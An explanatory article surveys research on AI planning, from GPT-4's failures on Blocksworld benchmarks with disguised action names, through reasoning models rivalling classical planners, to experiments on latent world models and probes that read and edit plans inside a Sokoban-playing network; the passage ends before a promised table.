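Between 2022 and 2024, researchers gave GPT-4 and similar models the rules of a puzzle and a description of the solved state. If good plans followed automatically from a world model and a goal, the models should have been able to solve the puzzle, but most of their plans broke the rules or missed the goal. GPT-4 could even write out rules of this kind itself. This looked like a dissociation between knowing what actions do and being able to plan with that knowledge. Newer models have closed most of the gap.

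### A puzzle with three blocks

Planning researchers have long used a puzzle called Blocksworld, in which a single hand moves blocks around on a table. There are four actions:

| Action | What must be true beforehand | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | The hand is empty, and X is on the table with nothing on it | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, and the hand is empty |
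| Unstack X from Y | The hand is empty, and X is on Y with nothing on it | The hand holds X, and Y has nothing on it |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and Y has nothing on it | X is on Y, and the hand is empty |

The conditions in the middle column are an action's preconditions, and those in the last column are its effects.

Suppose a green block is on a red one, with a blue block beside them on the table. The goal is to have red on blue and blue on green. This plan works:

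1. Unstack green from red.
2. Put down green.
3. Pick up blue.
4. Stack blue on green.
5. Pick up red.
6. Stack red on blue.

It is tempting to deal with the two parts of the goal in the order they come:

1. Unstack green from red.
2. Put down green.
3. Pick up red.
4. Stack red on blue.
5. Pick up blue.
6. Stack blue on green.

The fifth step breaks the rules because the red block is now on top of the blue one. Each part of the goal is easy by itself, but in this order the first gets in the way of the second. Someone could recite all four rules and still not notice this.

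The rules are a complete world model of the puzzle, but knowing them is different from finding a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. They thought language models had an advantage in knowing what actions do, because the models learn from text about almost everything, but were very bad at putting actions in an order that works. A model that suggests sensible steps for organising a wedding mostly shows that it knows what actions do, because few of the steps interfere with one another and nobody checks the plan strictly.

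### PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that does check plans strictly. It includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. Every prompt states the rules, and a program checks whether each action in the model's plan is possible and whether the plan reaches the goal.

GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 problems when the prompt included a worked example and 210 when it didn't. GPT-3 solved 6, and only 122 after extra training on 1,000 solved problems. Of 50 people given one problem each, 39 found a valid plan.

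In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues then disguised the puzzle by changing its names. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the fact that the hand was empty became "harmony". The rules kept the same structure, so the change would not affect a classical planner, which is a program that searches for a valid sequence of actions. Without a worked example, the number of problems GPT-4 solved fell from 210 to 1. When random strings replaced the names, it solved none. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's successes on the ordinary version probably came from matching patterns rather than from reasoning, which shouldn't depend on names.

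This is strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar words. But the 50 people saw only the ordinary version, and I suspect many of them would also have struggled to work out how to make one object "crave" another by attacking and feasting. So we can't tell from the drop how far GPT-4's planning was from people's on the disguised version.

Progress was slow for a while. By September 2024, the best conventional language model on the ordinary problems, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 per cent of them but only 0.8 per cent of the disguised ones.

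### Scoring knowledge and planning separately

A model that knew what actions do but couldn't plan should be good at predicting the results of actions and bad at writing plans. PlanBench has separate tests for these. Valmeekam and colleagues report the following scores on Blocksworld:

| Task | InstructGPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a plan | 6.8% | 34.3% |
| Write the cheapest plan | 5.8% | 33% |
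| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 6.6% | 48.1% |
| Check a plan and identify any fault | 12% | 58.6% |
| Predict the state after a sequence of actions | 0.6% | 31.8% |

GPT-4 was slightly worse at predicting what a sequence of actions would do than at writing a plan. This doesn't fit the explanation that its knowledge was intact and only its planning was faulty. It was given the rules but often failed to work out what they implied.

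The prediction test may understate what GPT-4 knew, because it covers a sequence of actions and one mistake anywhere can spoil the answer. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on world models, distinguishes between predicting one step and simulating many steps in a row without breaking the rules of the domain. GPT-4 might have been quite good at predicting single steps and bad at simulating many. A test on single actions would help settle this. ACPBench, a later benchmark by Harsha Kokel and co-authors, includes questions about single actions, such as whether an action is possible in a given state.

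Prediction and planning scores both rose a great deal between InstructGPT-3 and GPT-4, but two models are too few to show that models that predict better also tend to plan better, and GPT-4 was better at most things. One exception was a test in which the model saw a solved problem and then the same problem with the parts of its goal in a different order. InstructGPT-3 scored 77.8 per cent and GPT-4 scored 76.8 per cent, perhaps because copying the earlier answer was enough. To learn whether knowledge and planning are connected, we would want scores for many models that are about equally capable in other ways.

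### Leaving the search to a planner

A language model that knows the rules but is bad at searching could write down the rules and let a classical planner do the search. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-4 in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*. They gave it short descriptions of 41 actions, such as a household robot using a microwave, across three domains and asked for each action's preconditions and effects in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems.

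People who knew PDDL found 59 errors in the result, of which three were syntax errors and the rest were factual. The corrected rules contained 433 parameters and conditions, so there was about one error for every seven. For example, GPT-4's rule for picking something up from a piece of furniture did not account for the possibility that another object might be on top. Its rule for mashing food listed both an effect and its opposite. GPT-4 could correct all the errors when someone described them in ordinary English, although a few needed more than one attempt.

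Guan and colleagues then compared three ways of using the corrected rules on 27 household tasks and 21 delivery tasks:

| Method | Household | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the plan | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 writes the plan and revises it after a program points out errors | 48% | 33% |
| A classical planner finds the plan | 95% | 100% |

This demonstrates the dissociation better than the PlanBench scores do, because GPT-4 had the same corrected rules as the planner, translated into English. The difference in their results must come from how each used those rules. The planner's few failures came from GPT-4's mistakes in translating the user's instructions into a formal goal.

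But the planner succeeded only after people had repaired the rules. With the original rules, it could have produced a plan that followed them but was impossible to carry out in the kitchen. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 was a useful source of knowledge about actions, but not that its knowledge was complete.

GPT-4's plans were better than the planner's at handling things the formal rules didn't cover. The planner sometimes did odd things that no rule forbade, such as leaving a knife on the toaster, while GPT-4 rarely did. GPT-4 also followed instructions about order that the rules couldn't express, even in plans that failed for other reasons.

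### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it within a week. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8 per cent of those with misleading names, and 37.3 per cent of those with random names.

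o1-preview was much less reliable on larger problems, solving 23.6 per cent of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, even with ordinary names. When the researchers altered 100 small problems to make them impossible, the model correctly said so for 27 and wrote out a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents a problem. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) showed in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that pairing o1 models with a program that checks their plans improves the results and guarantees that any plan the pair accepts is correct.

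These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), later updated to include a 2026 model, uses far harder problems. It has 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some of the plans have more than 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt at each task and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor.

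| Solver | Tasks solved out of 360, ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The old gap is mostly gone in Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested. It solved slightly more tasks than the best planner when the names were ordinary, and slightly fewer when they were random. GPT-4 solved over 99 per cent fewer problems when the names were disguised, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 per cent fewer.

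Recognising the disguised domains doesn't seem to explain Gemini's success. Its written reasoning shows that it regularly identified four of the eight domains, for instance by recognising a grid in which something pushes boxes as the puzzle Sokoban, but never identified the other four. If its success depended on recognition, the disguise should have reduced its score much more in the domains it didn't recognise. But it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't.

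Results differ widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where a worker collects spanners to tighten nuts, and the best planner solved 38. In Rovers, where vehicles on another planet collect samples and send back data, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns.

Classical planners still use far less computing power than language models, never return an invalid plan, and are much better at finding the shortest plan. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their results don't show whether newer models are better than o1-preview at recognising impossible problems.

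### Losing track of the state

An agent that acts one step at a time needs to know both the rules and the current state of its environment. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, asked whether language models fail at long tasks because they lose track of that state. They built three simulated environments in which an agent moves objects between rooms and containers, finds its way through locked doors, or runs a series of software tools that depend on one another's results.

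Song and Cai varied the number of things the agent had to track, which they call state size, and the number of conditions each action depended on. The agent kept a written record of the current state. At each step, a language model read the record, chose an action, and updated the record after seeing the result. The simulator stored the true state, so Song and Cai could compare it with the agent's record at every step.

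The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, with 100 runs at each of 16 combinations of settings. In the task with rooms and containers, the agent always succeeded at a state size of 5, succeeded less often at 10, and always failed at 20 and 40. A finer search with the fewest conditions put the boundary at about 14. Song and Cai compare this to water, which changes little as it warms and then suddenly boils, but they don't claim that it is a phase transition in the physical sense.

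To find out what failed first, they noted when the record's accuracy, averaged over a few steps, first fell below half in each run, and when the agent first tried an action that was impossible in the true state. Among failed runs near the boundary in which both happened, the record failed first in 71 to 78 per cent, depending on the environment and the model. Both happened at the same step in most of the others, and the invalid action came first in at most 3 per cent. The median lead was two steps. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in the task with rooms and containers, the record's average accuracy fell from 84 per cent three steps before the first invalid action to 68, then 51, then 39 per cent at the action itself.

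The order of events is convincing, partly because the test is demanding. A single wrong fact can make an action invalid, but the test counted the record as failed only when it was mostly wrong. It is less clear that the record's failure explains bad planning in general. In this design, the model chooses its action by reading the record, so a wrong record is bound to cause invalid actions. An agent that worked out a whole plan in advance could fail in some other way. Correcting the record mid-run and seeing whether the agent recovered would test the explanation directly.

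The change also may not be as sudden as boiling. Song and Cai chose the task with rooms and containers for their main experiment partly because success had dropped sharply in a small trial, so it isn't surprising that it dropped sharply again. State size also doubled with each setting, and measurements that far apart can make even a gradual decline look sudden. Song and Cai say that stronger models reach the boundary later, but their estimates put it at 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

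The collapse was also of a state representation, not a world model. The agent might have known that a locked door needs a key but been wrong about whether it had the key.

### Why the plans failed

One explanation of the older failures is that the models knew what actions do but didn't apply that knowledge, like the overtrained rats that still knew what a lever produced but pressed it regardless. The best evidence for this comes from the disguised puzzle, where Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a dictionary that translated the disguised names back into ordinary ones. GPT-4 was good at translation and could solve about a third of the ordinary problems, so it should have been able to translate the disguised problems and solve about a third of them, but it solved only 10 per cent.

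In another test from the 2023 study, a program told GPT-4 which rule its plan had broken and asked it to try again, up to 15 times. GPT-4 then solved 41 of 50 ordinary Blocksworld problems it had previously failed. This suggests that it could often use a rule once the program pointed it out, though some of the successes may have come just from having more attempts. With disguised names, the same help led GPT-4 to solve only 5 of 50 problems it had previously failed.

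A second possibility is that small errors add up. If a model has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, it will complete a 6-step plan about 94 per cent of the time but a 200-step plan only 13 per cent of the time. On this view, any long task would go wrong in the same way, whether or not it involved planning.

Errors accumulating over the steps of a plan don't explain GPT-4's failures very well. If it had got each step right 88 per cent of the time, it would have solved about 77 per cent of two-step problems and 13 per cent of 16-step ones. But Valmeekam and colleagues found that it wasn't reliably better at problems with shorter solutions.

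A constant rate of error doesn't fit o1-preview either. Even if all the small problems had needed only two steps, its 97.8 per cent success rate would imply a 64 per cent chance of completing 40 steps correctly. It scored 23.6 per cent on problems of 20 to 40 steps. Each step presumably gets harder when there are more blocks to keep track of, which would fit Song and Cai's results. o1-preview also seemed to have a limit on how much reasoning it could do, and it may have reached that limit on the longer problems.

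The remaining explanation is that GPT-4's knowledge was shallower than it looked. It could state that a block must have nothing on it before the hand picks it up, but this may have been closer to a familiar sentence than to something it could reason with. Its poor predictions on PlanBench, its errors in writing rules and its dependence on familiar names all support this explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues found further support when they judged its plans again under much looser rules, on which every action is always possible and whatever becomes true stays true. About 39 per cent of the plans still didn't reach the goal. Those plans lacked actions that the goal required, so overlooked preconditions weren't their only fault.

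I think shallow knowledge and failure to apply it both contributed to GPT-4's results. They are hard to tell apart, because a model that states a rule correctly and then breaks it may have known the rule and not used it, or may never have really known it. More reasoning before the answer should help a model that doesn't apply what it knows, but shouldn't do much for one that lacks the knowledge. The large improvement with reasoning models therefore suggests that GPT-4 knew the rules but didn't use them, though not decisively, because the reasoning models' training could also have improved their knowledge.

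Both explanations fit Gemini 3.1 Pro's remaining failures less well. It can plan when the names in the rules are meaningless, so it must be able to apply rules it has only just read. Yet it failed 9 of the 45 tasks in Miconic, where a lift takes passengers to their floors, while all three classical planners solved every one. These tasks need almost no ingenuity, since the lift can carry people one at a time, but they have up to 470 passengers, and LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 steps. Occasional slips over such long plans are a more plausible cause. They aren't inevitable, because GPT-5 produced a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps. To have a 50% chance of producing a plan that long without an error, a model can make no more than about one error in every 2,500 steps.

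## Does an accurate world model produce better planning?

Guan and colleagues kept the world model fixed and changed the planner. They gave GPT-4 and a classical planner the same corrected rules, and only the classical planner could use them reliably. To look for a law that predicts planning from world modelling, we need to keep the planner fixed and see whether plans improve when the model does. The theorems about competent agents don't help, because they derive a world model from competence. Several experiments from 2026 do vary the model, and two of them make it perfect.

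### Trying actions in an exact copy

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, try out actions before committing to them. A program carried out the proposed actions in a copy of the environment's current state and showed the model up to three pictures of the result. The copy was exact, so its predictions were always right.

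The agent faced four kinds of task. In FrozenLake, it guides a figure across the ice to a gift while avoiding holes. In Navigation, it moves through a room in first-person view towards a target. In PrimitiveSkill, it controls a robot arm that picks up and places objects, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes onto marked squares.

Each model did the tasks in three modes. In the first, it wasn't told about the simulator. In the second, it could use the simulator or ignore it. In the third, it was instructed to simulate actions before taking them.

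| Model | Success, simulator hidden | Optional | Compulsory | Episodes with any use when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
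| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

With the optional simulator, six models did worse, one did the same, and the other two, both GPT-5 models, improved slightly. GPT-5's success rose from 77 to 89 per cent in FrozenLake and from 6 to 14 per cent in Sokoban, but fell from 74 to 71 per cent in Navigation. These percentages correspond to 64 episodes in which GPT-5 succeeded only with the simulator available and 58 in which it succeeded only without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

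A limit on turns probably explains much of the drop in the compulsory mode, so the drop is weaker evidence that simulation does harm than it looks. Each episode ended after 15 turns, and simulations counted as turns, just as real actions did. GPT-4o-mini ran about 12 simulations per episode in this mode, which left only two or three turns to act. GPT-5 finished FrozenLake in fewer than six turns on average, and it did slightly better there with compulsory simulation (91 per cent) than with optional simulation.

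Qian and colleagues read 60 episodes whose outcome had changed with the simulator, and listed eight reasons why it helped and eight why it hurt. GPT-4o then compared the records of every changed episode and picked a main reason, agreeing with the human label in 49 of the 60. In these tasks, the simulator helped mainly by improving the agent's plan or its understanding of the current state. When it hurt, the agent had often got stuck in a loop or kept replanning without making progress. Qian and colleagues conclude that agents are bad at deciding what to simulate, interpreting the result and knowing when to act on it.

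That may be right, but these labels are weak evidence for it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in only one of its 300 Navigation episodes, yet its outcome differed between the hidden and optional modes in 31 per cent of them. The simulator can't have caused those differences, so they must come from the longer instructions or from chance. Chance could matter because each model attempted each episode only once per mode. GPT-4o could probably still have given a plausible reason for many of the differences.

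The instructions also described the simulator as "predictive, not authoritative", although it was exact, so a model that distrusted it was partly following instructions. All nine models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, if accurate predictions were enough to improve planning, at least some of these agents should have clearly benefited from having them. Reluctance to use the simulator doesn't fully explain the result either, because Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every episode and its success rate fell by eight points.

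### A planner that misjudges distance

Some planners follow a fixed procedure that always uses their world model. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studies one such planner in TwoRoom, a simulated arena with two rooms connected by a door. An encoder turns each picture of the arena into an embedding, a list of 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates which embedding will follow each action.

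The planner receives a picture of the goal. It samples 300 sequences of actions, imagines where each would lead, keeps the best 30, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this many times. The best sequence is the one with the lowest cost, which is the squared distance between the imagined final embedding and the embedding of the goal:

*cost = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖²*

The planner reached 94.0 per cent of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26.0 per cent of those 100 steps away. In an earlier paper, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), Singh compared three versions of the model. The versions that predicted one step ahead more accurately reached more of the nearby goals, but accuracy didn't predict which versions would reach the distant ones.

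Singh found that small errors added up slowly as the model predicted further ahead. Even at 75 steps, the error in the predicted embedding was only 19 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing had moved, and the planner never used predictions more than 25 steps ahead.

The trouble was the cost. Singh compared how far apart pairs of positions were in the arena with how far apart their embeddings were:

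| True distance (arena units) | Average distance between embeddings |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

Beyond about 80 units, the distance between embeddings hardly changes with actual distance, and it shrinks slightly at the greatest distances. The planner could therefore lower its cost by moving away from the goal. In 26 of its 37 failures at the longer range, it finished further from the goal than it had started.

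The embeddings did contain the information the planner needed. A simple linear formula could recover a position from its embedding with an average error of 1.72 units. Singh left the encoder and predictor unchanged and tried two new costs. One was the distance between the decoded positions. The other was an estimate of how many steps it would take to get from one picture to another, which a small network learned from the number of steps between frames in recordings. Singh also tried both on the weights that the model's original developers had released. With 50 attempts at goals 100 steps away, the success rates were:

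| Cost | Singh's version | Original developers' version |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Estimated number of steps | 98% | 34% |

Singh thinks the estimate of steps did best on the first version because it accounted for the wall. Two positions on either side of the wall can be close together but many steps apart. For pairs the same straight-line distance apart, the network's estimate was 24 per cent higher if the wall lay between them.

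The results also show that accuracy matters once the cost function is sensible. The developers' version had about three and a half times the one-step error of Singh's, and it did worse with both new cost functions. Its imagined embeddings differed more from real ones, so the network's estimates were less reliable, even after Singh also trained the network on imagined embeddings.

This is convincing evidence about the cost, because nothing else changed and the gains were very large. The comparison between versions is weaker evidence. Singh trained each of the four versions only once, in one simple environment, and the two whose embeddings tracked distance well also used a shorter history and a different action format. Singh says that versions with lower one-step accuracy succeeded more at long range, but the figures don't quite support this. Among the three versions whose error was measured,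 the one with the middle error succeeded least.

### Goals beyond the imagined path

A planner that uses a sensible measure of distance can still go wrong if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects. They paired five existing image or video encoders with predictors they trained themselves.

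Alrasheed and colleagues first tested the models without letting them control the arm. At various points in an expert's demonstration, they used a model to predict where the expert's next five steps and 100 random alternatives would lead. They then compared each predicted outcome with a later state from the demonstration. They counted the model as reliable if, on average, no more than 10 of the random sequences came closer to that state than the expert's.

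The models met this standard only for targets up to five or ten steps ahead, depending on the encoder, while the tasks took an expert between 16 and 53 steps. When the target was 20 steps ahead, about 33 of the 100 random sequences beat the expert's with V-JEPA 2.1, the encoder that performed most consistently across the tests. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but met the standard only over the same range. Having the original predictor simulate 20 steps instead of five was enough for the expert's sequence to beat every random one.

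Next, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, so that every prediction was correct, and let the planner control the arm. The planner still looked five steps ahead, and its target was a later state in an expert's demonstration. It succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes when the target was five steps ahead and 41 per cent when it was 20 steps ahead. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40 per cent of episodes at 20 steps.

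A planner that looks only five steps ahead can choose badly even if it predicts those steps perfectly, because the best first five steps may not bring the arm closer to the target. To move an object, for example, the gripper may first have to go round to the other side of it, but the planner will send the gripper straight toward the target.

On eight of the tasks, with targets 20 steps ahead, they varied both the predictor and the length of the imagined path:

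| Predictor | Success imagining 5 steps | Success imagining 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Real simulator | 3.8% | 55.0% |

The simulator, which predicts perfectly, did worse than the learned model on short paths and better on long ones. The planners' different cost functions may explain part of this, since the simulator's planner measured distance between true positions and the learned model's planner measured distance between embeddings. But the results in the table fit the idea that accuracy improves planning only when the planner looks far enough ahead.

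Intermediate targets can also bring the goal within range. Planning five steps ahead with the learned model, using only a picture of the finished task, succeeded in 30 per cent of episodes. Planning 30 steps ahead with the same amount of computing raised this to 47 per cent, and using a series of intermediate targets, each five steps ahead, raised it to 76 per cent. But these targets came from an expert who had already completed the same episode, and dividing a task into manageable stages is a large part of planning it.

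The figure of five to ten steps depends on the five-step path and on the cut-off of 10 random sequences, so it shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of the models. Six of the 16 tasks were still within the limit at 20 steps, the longest distance tested. Alrasheed and colleagues didn't find a longer range in recordings of a real robot, but they didn't control the robot.

### Which errors matter

An average measure of accuracy also doesn't show where a model's errors are. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, varied where the errors were while keeping the total almost constant. Their agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Of the 12 numbers describing the grid, six mattered to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six described distractions. Planning succeeded 97 per cent of the time with a model whose errors were all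 in the distractions, and 37 per cent of the time with one whose errors were mostly in the numbers that mattered.

Which prediction errors affect planning depends on the goal. Mispredicting a colour did no harm in the original task. When Wang and colleagues changed the task so that the colour showed which of two squares was safe, the same error reduced success from 97 to 82 per cent.

These errors came from adding random noise to a perfect model. Among seven models that learned from data, neither total error nor error in the relevant numbers reliably predicted success. One model, trained only on the relevant numbers, had the lowest error in those numbers of the seven, but its planner succeeded 4 per cent of the time.

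*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account. A planner only compares candidate plans, so an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change its choice. Suppose three plans would end 3, 5 and 9 metres from the goal. If a model predicts 13, 15 and 19 metres, it is wrong by 10 metres every time, but the planner still picks the best plan. If a model predicts 4.5, 4 and 9 metres, it is never wrong by more than 1.5 metres, but the planner picks the second-best plan.

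They prove a limit on how much such errors can cost. Let *ĉₖ* be the predicted cost of plan *k* and *cₖ* its true cost. We may multiply all the predictions by one positive number *a* and add another number *b*, since this doesn't change their order. If every adjusted prediction is then within *ε* of the truth, the plan the planner chooses satisfies:

*true cost of chosen plan − true cost of best plan ≤ 2ε*

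The proof is short. The chosen plan's true cost is at most *ε* above its adjusted prediction. That prediction is no higher than the best plan's adjusted prediction, which is at most *ε* above the best plan's true cost. The chosen plan's true cost is therefore at most 2*ε* above the best plan's. In the example, the second model's choice is 2 metres worse than the best, within the limit of 3 metres.

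Lu and colleagues trained existing models further in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. Prediction error fell in all 18, but in their preliminary data, action choices clearly improved in only seven. They then measured how much training had reduced the error that can change how plans are ranked. This reduction had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices on separate test data, compared with 0.61 for the reduction in ordinary prediction error.

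Their results also limit how far we can generalise from Singh's. In every model and task they tested, including TwoRoom, mistaken predictions caused more of the bad choices than the distance measure did when planners looked 25 steps ahead. A bad objective seems to be the main problem for distant goals but not for near ones.

Success rates can hide bad choices too. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) describes planners that often passed over a successful sequence of actions they had already found, but reached their goals anyway. A planner that replans from a new observation every few steps has many chances to correct a poor choice.

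### What a law would have to say

The simplest candidate law is that a more accurate world model leads to better plans, other things being equal. These experiments suggest some of the things that would have to be equal.

For a more accurate world model to improve planning, the agent must have a reason to consult the model and must act on what it learns. Its objective must rank imagined outcomes by how easily the goal can be reached from them. The agent must imagine far enough ahead to reach the goal, or have a nearer target on the way. The added accuracy must also affect the comparison between plans, and at least one of the plans considered must be good. Alrasheed and colleagues tested this last condition by letting a world model choose among eight action sequences proposed by a separate robot policy. This raised success from 65 to 77 per cent on the main tasks, but success stayed below 7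 per cent on tasks with new objects or movements, for which the policy rarely proposed anything useful.

Meeting the other conditions helps very little without a reasonably accurate model. In another of their tests, a planner with intermediate targets succeeded in 76 per cent of episodes with trained predictors and 0.8 per cent with untrained ones. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) reports that language model agents using the most accurate of several learned world models mostly did better than agents with no world model, while agents using less accurate ones often did worse.

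Adding conditions can make a law trivial. If an agent predicts every outcome correctly, ranks outcomes perfectly, considers every plan and always follows the best one, it plans perfectly by definition. A useful law would quantify how much planning improves when the model is better but still imperfect. Lu and colleagues' inequality is a small example, though it covers only the plans the planner considers and treats the objective as given.

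Testing an empirical version would require experiments that vary accuracy and the other conditions independently, as Alrasheed and colleagues partly did with accuracy and the length of the imagined path. The results would count against it if agents met all the conditions and their predictions improved in ways that distinguished good plans from bad ones, but their plans did not improve.

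## Plans and world models inside trained networks

In the experiments on imagined paths, engineers built the world model and the planner as separate programs, so researchers didn't have to search for them. Other networks start with neither and learn to choose actions by trial and error, but some behave as though they plan. To find out whether they do, researchers examine activations, the numbers a network computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action.

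### What would count as evidence

Suppose a network plays a board game, and a probe (a small model trained to read specific information from the network's activations) can recover the position of every piece. The network would then have a state representation, but not necessarily a world model.

A probe might also recover moves that the network will make later. This is better evidence of a plan, but future behaviour can be predictable without one. Anyone who knows where a tram is can name its next five stops, because its route is fixed. The probe might also be computing the moves itself. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw observation, or on a network with random weights. If that probe does much worse, the original network must have done most of the computation.

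Researchers can then change the activations so that the probe decodes a different plan, and see whether the network carries out the new plan. If it does, the activations help to produce the behaviour. But they could still encode a list of instructions that came from a fixed habit, without any prediction of their results. To show that a network plans with a world model, researchers also need to find a mechanism that predicts the results of actions and uses those predictions to build or reject plans.

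*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning in a way that suits networks without a separate world model. Under this definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences by any method, and acts under their influence.

### A network that learned to play Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The version that researchers use has an 8 by 8 grid with walls and four boxes. The agent can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

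In 2019 Arthur Guez and co-authors designed a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) and trained it to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning that it received rewards but no model of the game. Its memory consists of grids of numbers laid out like the board, and it keeps this memory from one move to the next. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation.

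Guez and colleagues argued that DRC plans. Their evidence was that it learned from relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes, and did better with extra time, which they gave it by showing it the same board repeatedly and ignoring the moves it chose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and found that six of these repeats, or thinking steps, raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, while more than 16 helped slightly less. In levels that it solved only with the six extra steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

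This is consistent with planning but doesn't prove it. Extra time might also help a network that applies many rules of thumb, because it could apply more of them before moving.

### Reading and editing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Their main probes used only a square's 32 activations in one layer and had just 160 parameters, so they could hardly have solved the puzzle themselves. They predicted far better than probes given the raw board. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

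The routes also changed while the network was computing. In some levels a short route for a box appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, but they give only examples and don't report how often it happened. When they held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, the predicted arrows matched its later behaviour more and more closely over those steps.

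To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short and a long solution. For each answer a probe can give, it has learned 32 weights, *w*. Adding these to the activations *g* at a square pushes the probe towards that answer:

*g′ = g + w*

They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

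| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets. The levels have only two obvious solutions, so anything that disrupts the short route may send the agent along the long one. The probe weights were still much more reliable, especially in the last layer.

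Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels, where they edited the plan at one square at a time. If *h* is the list of activations and *p* the probe's weights for a direction, the probe's score for that direction is *p·h*. They made the smallest change that would raise this score to a chosen value *α*:

*h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) × p/‖p‖²*

The next table compares how well each probe predicted the future with how often editing its reading changed what the agent did. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and misses. For the best-case results, the researchers tried every other direction or option and counted a success if any worked.

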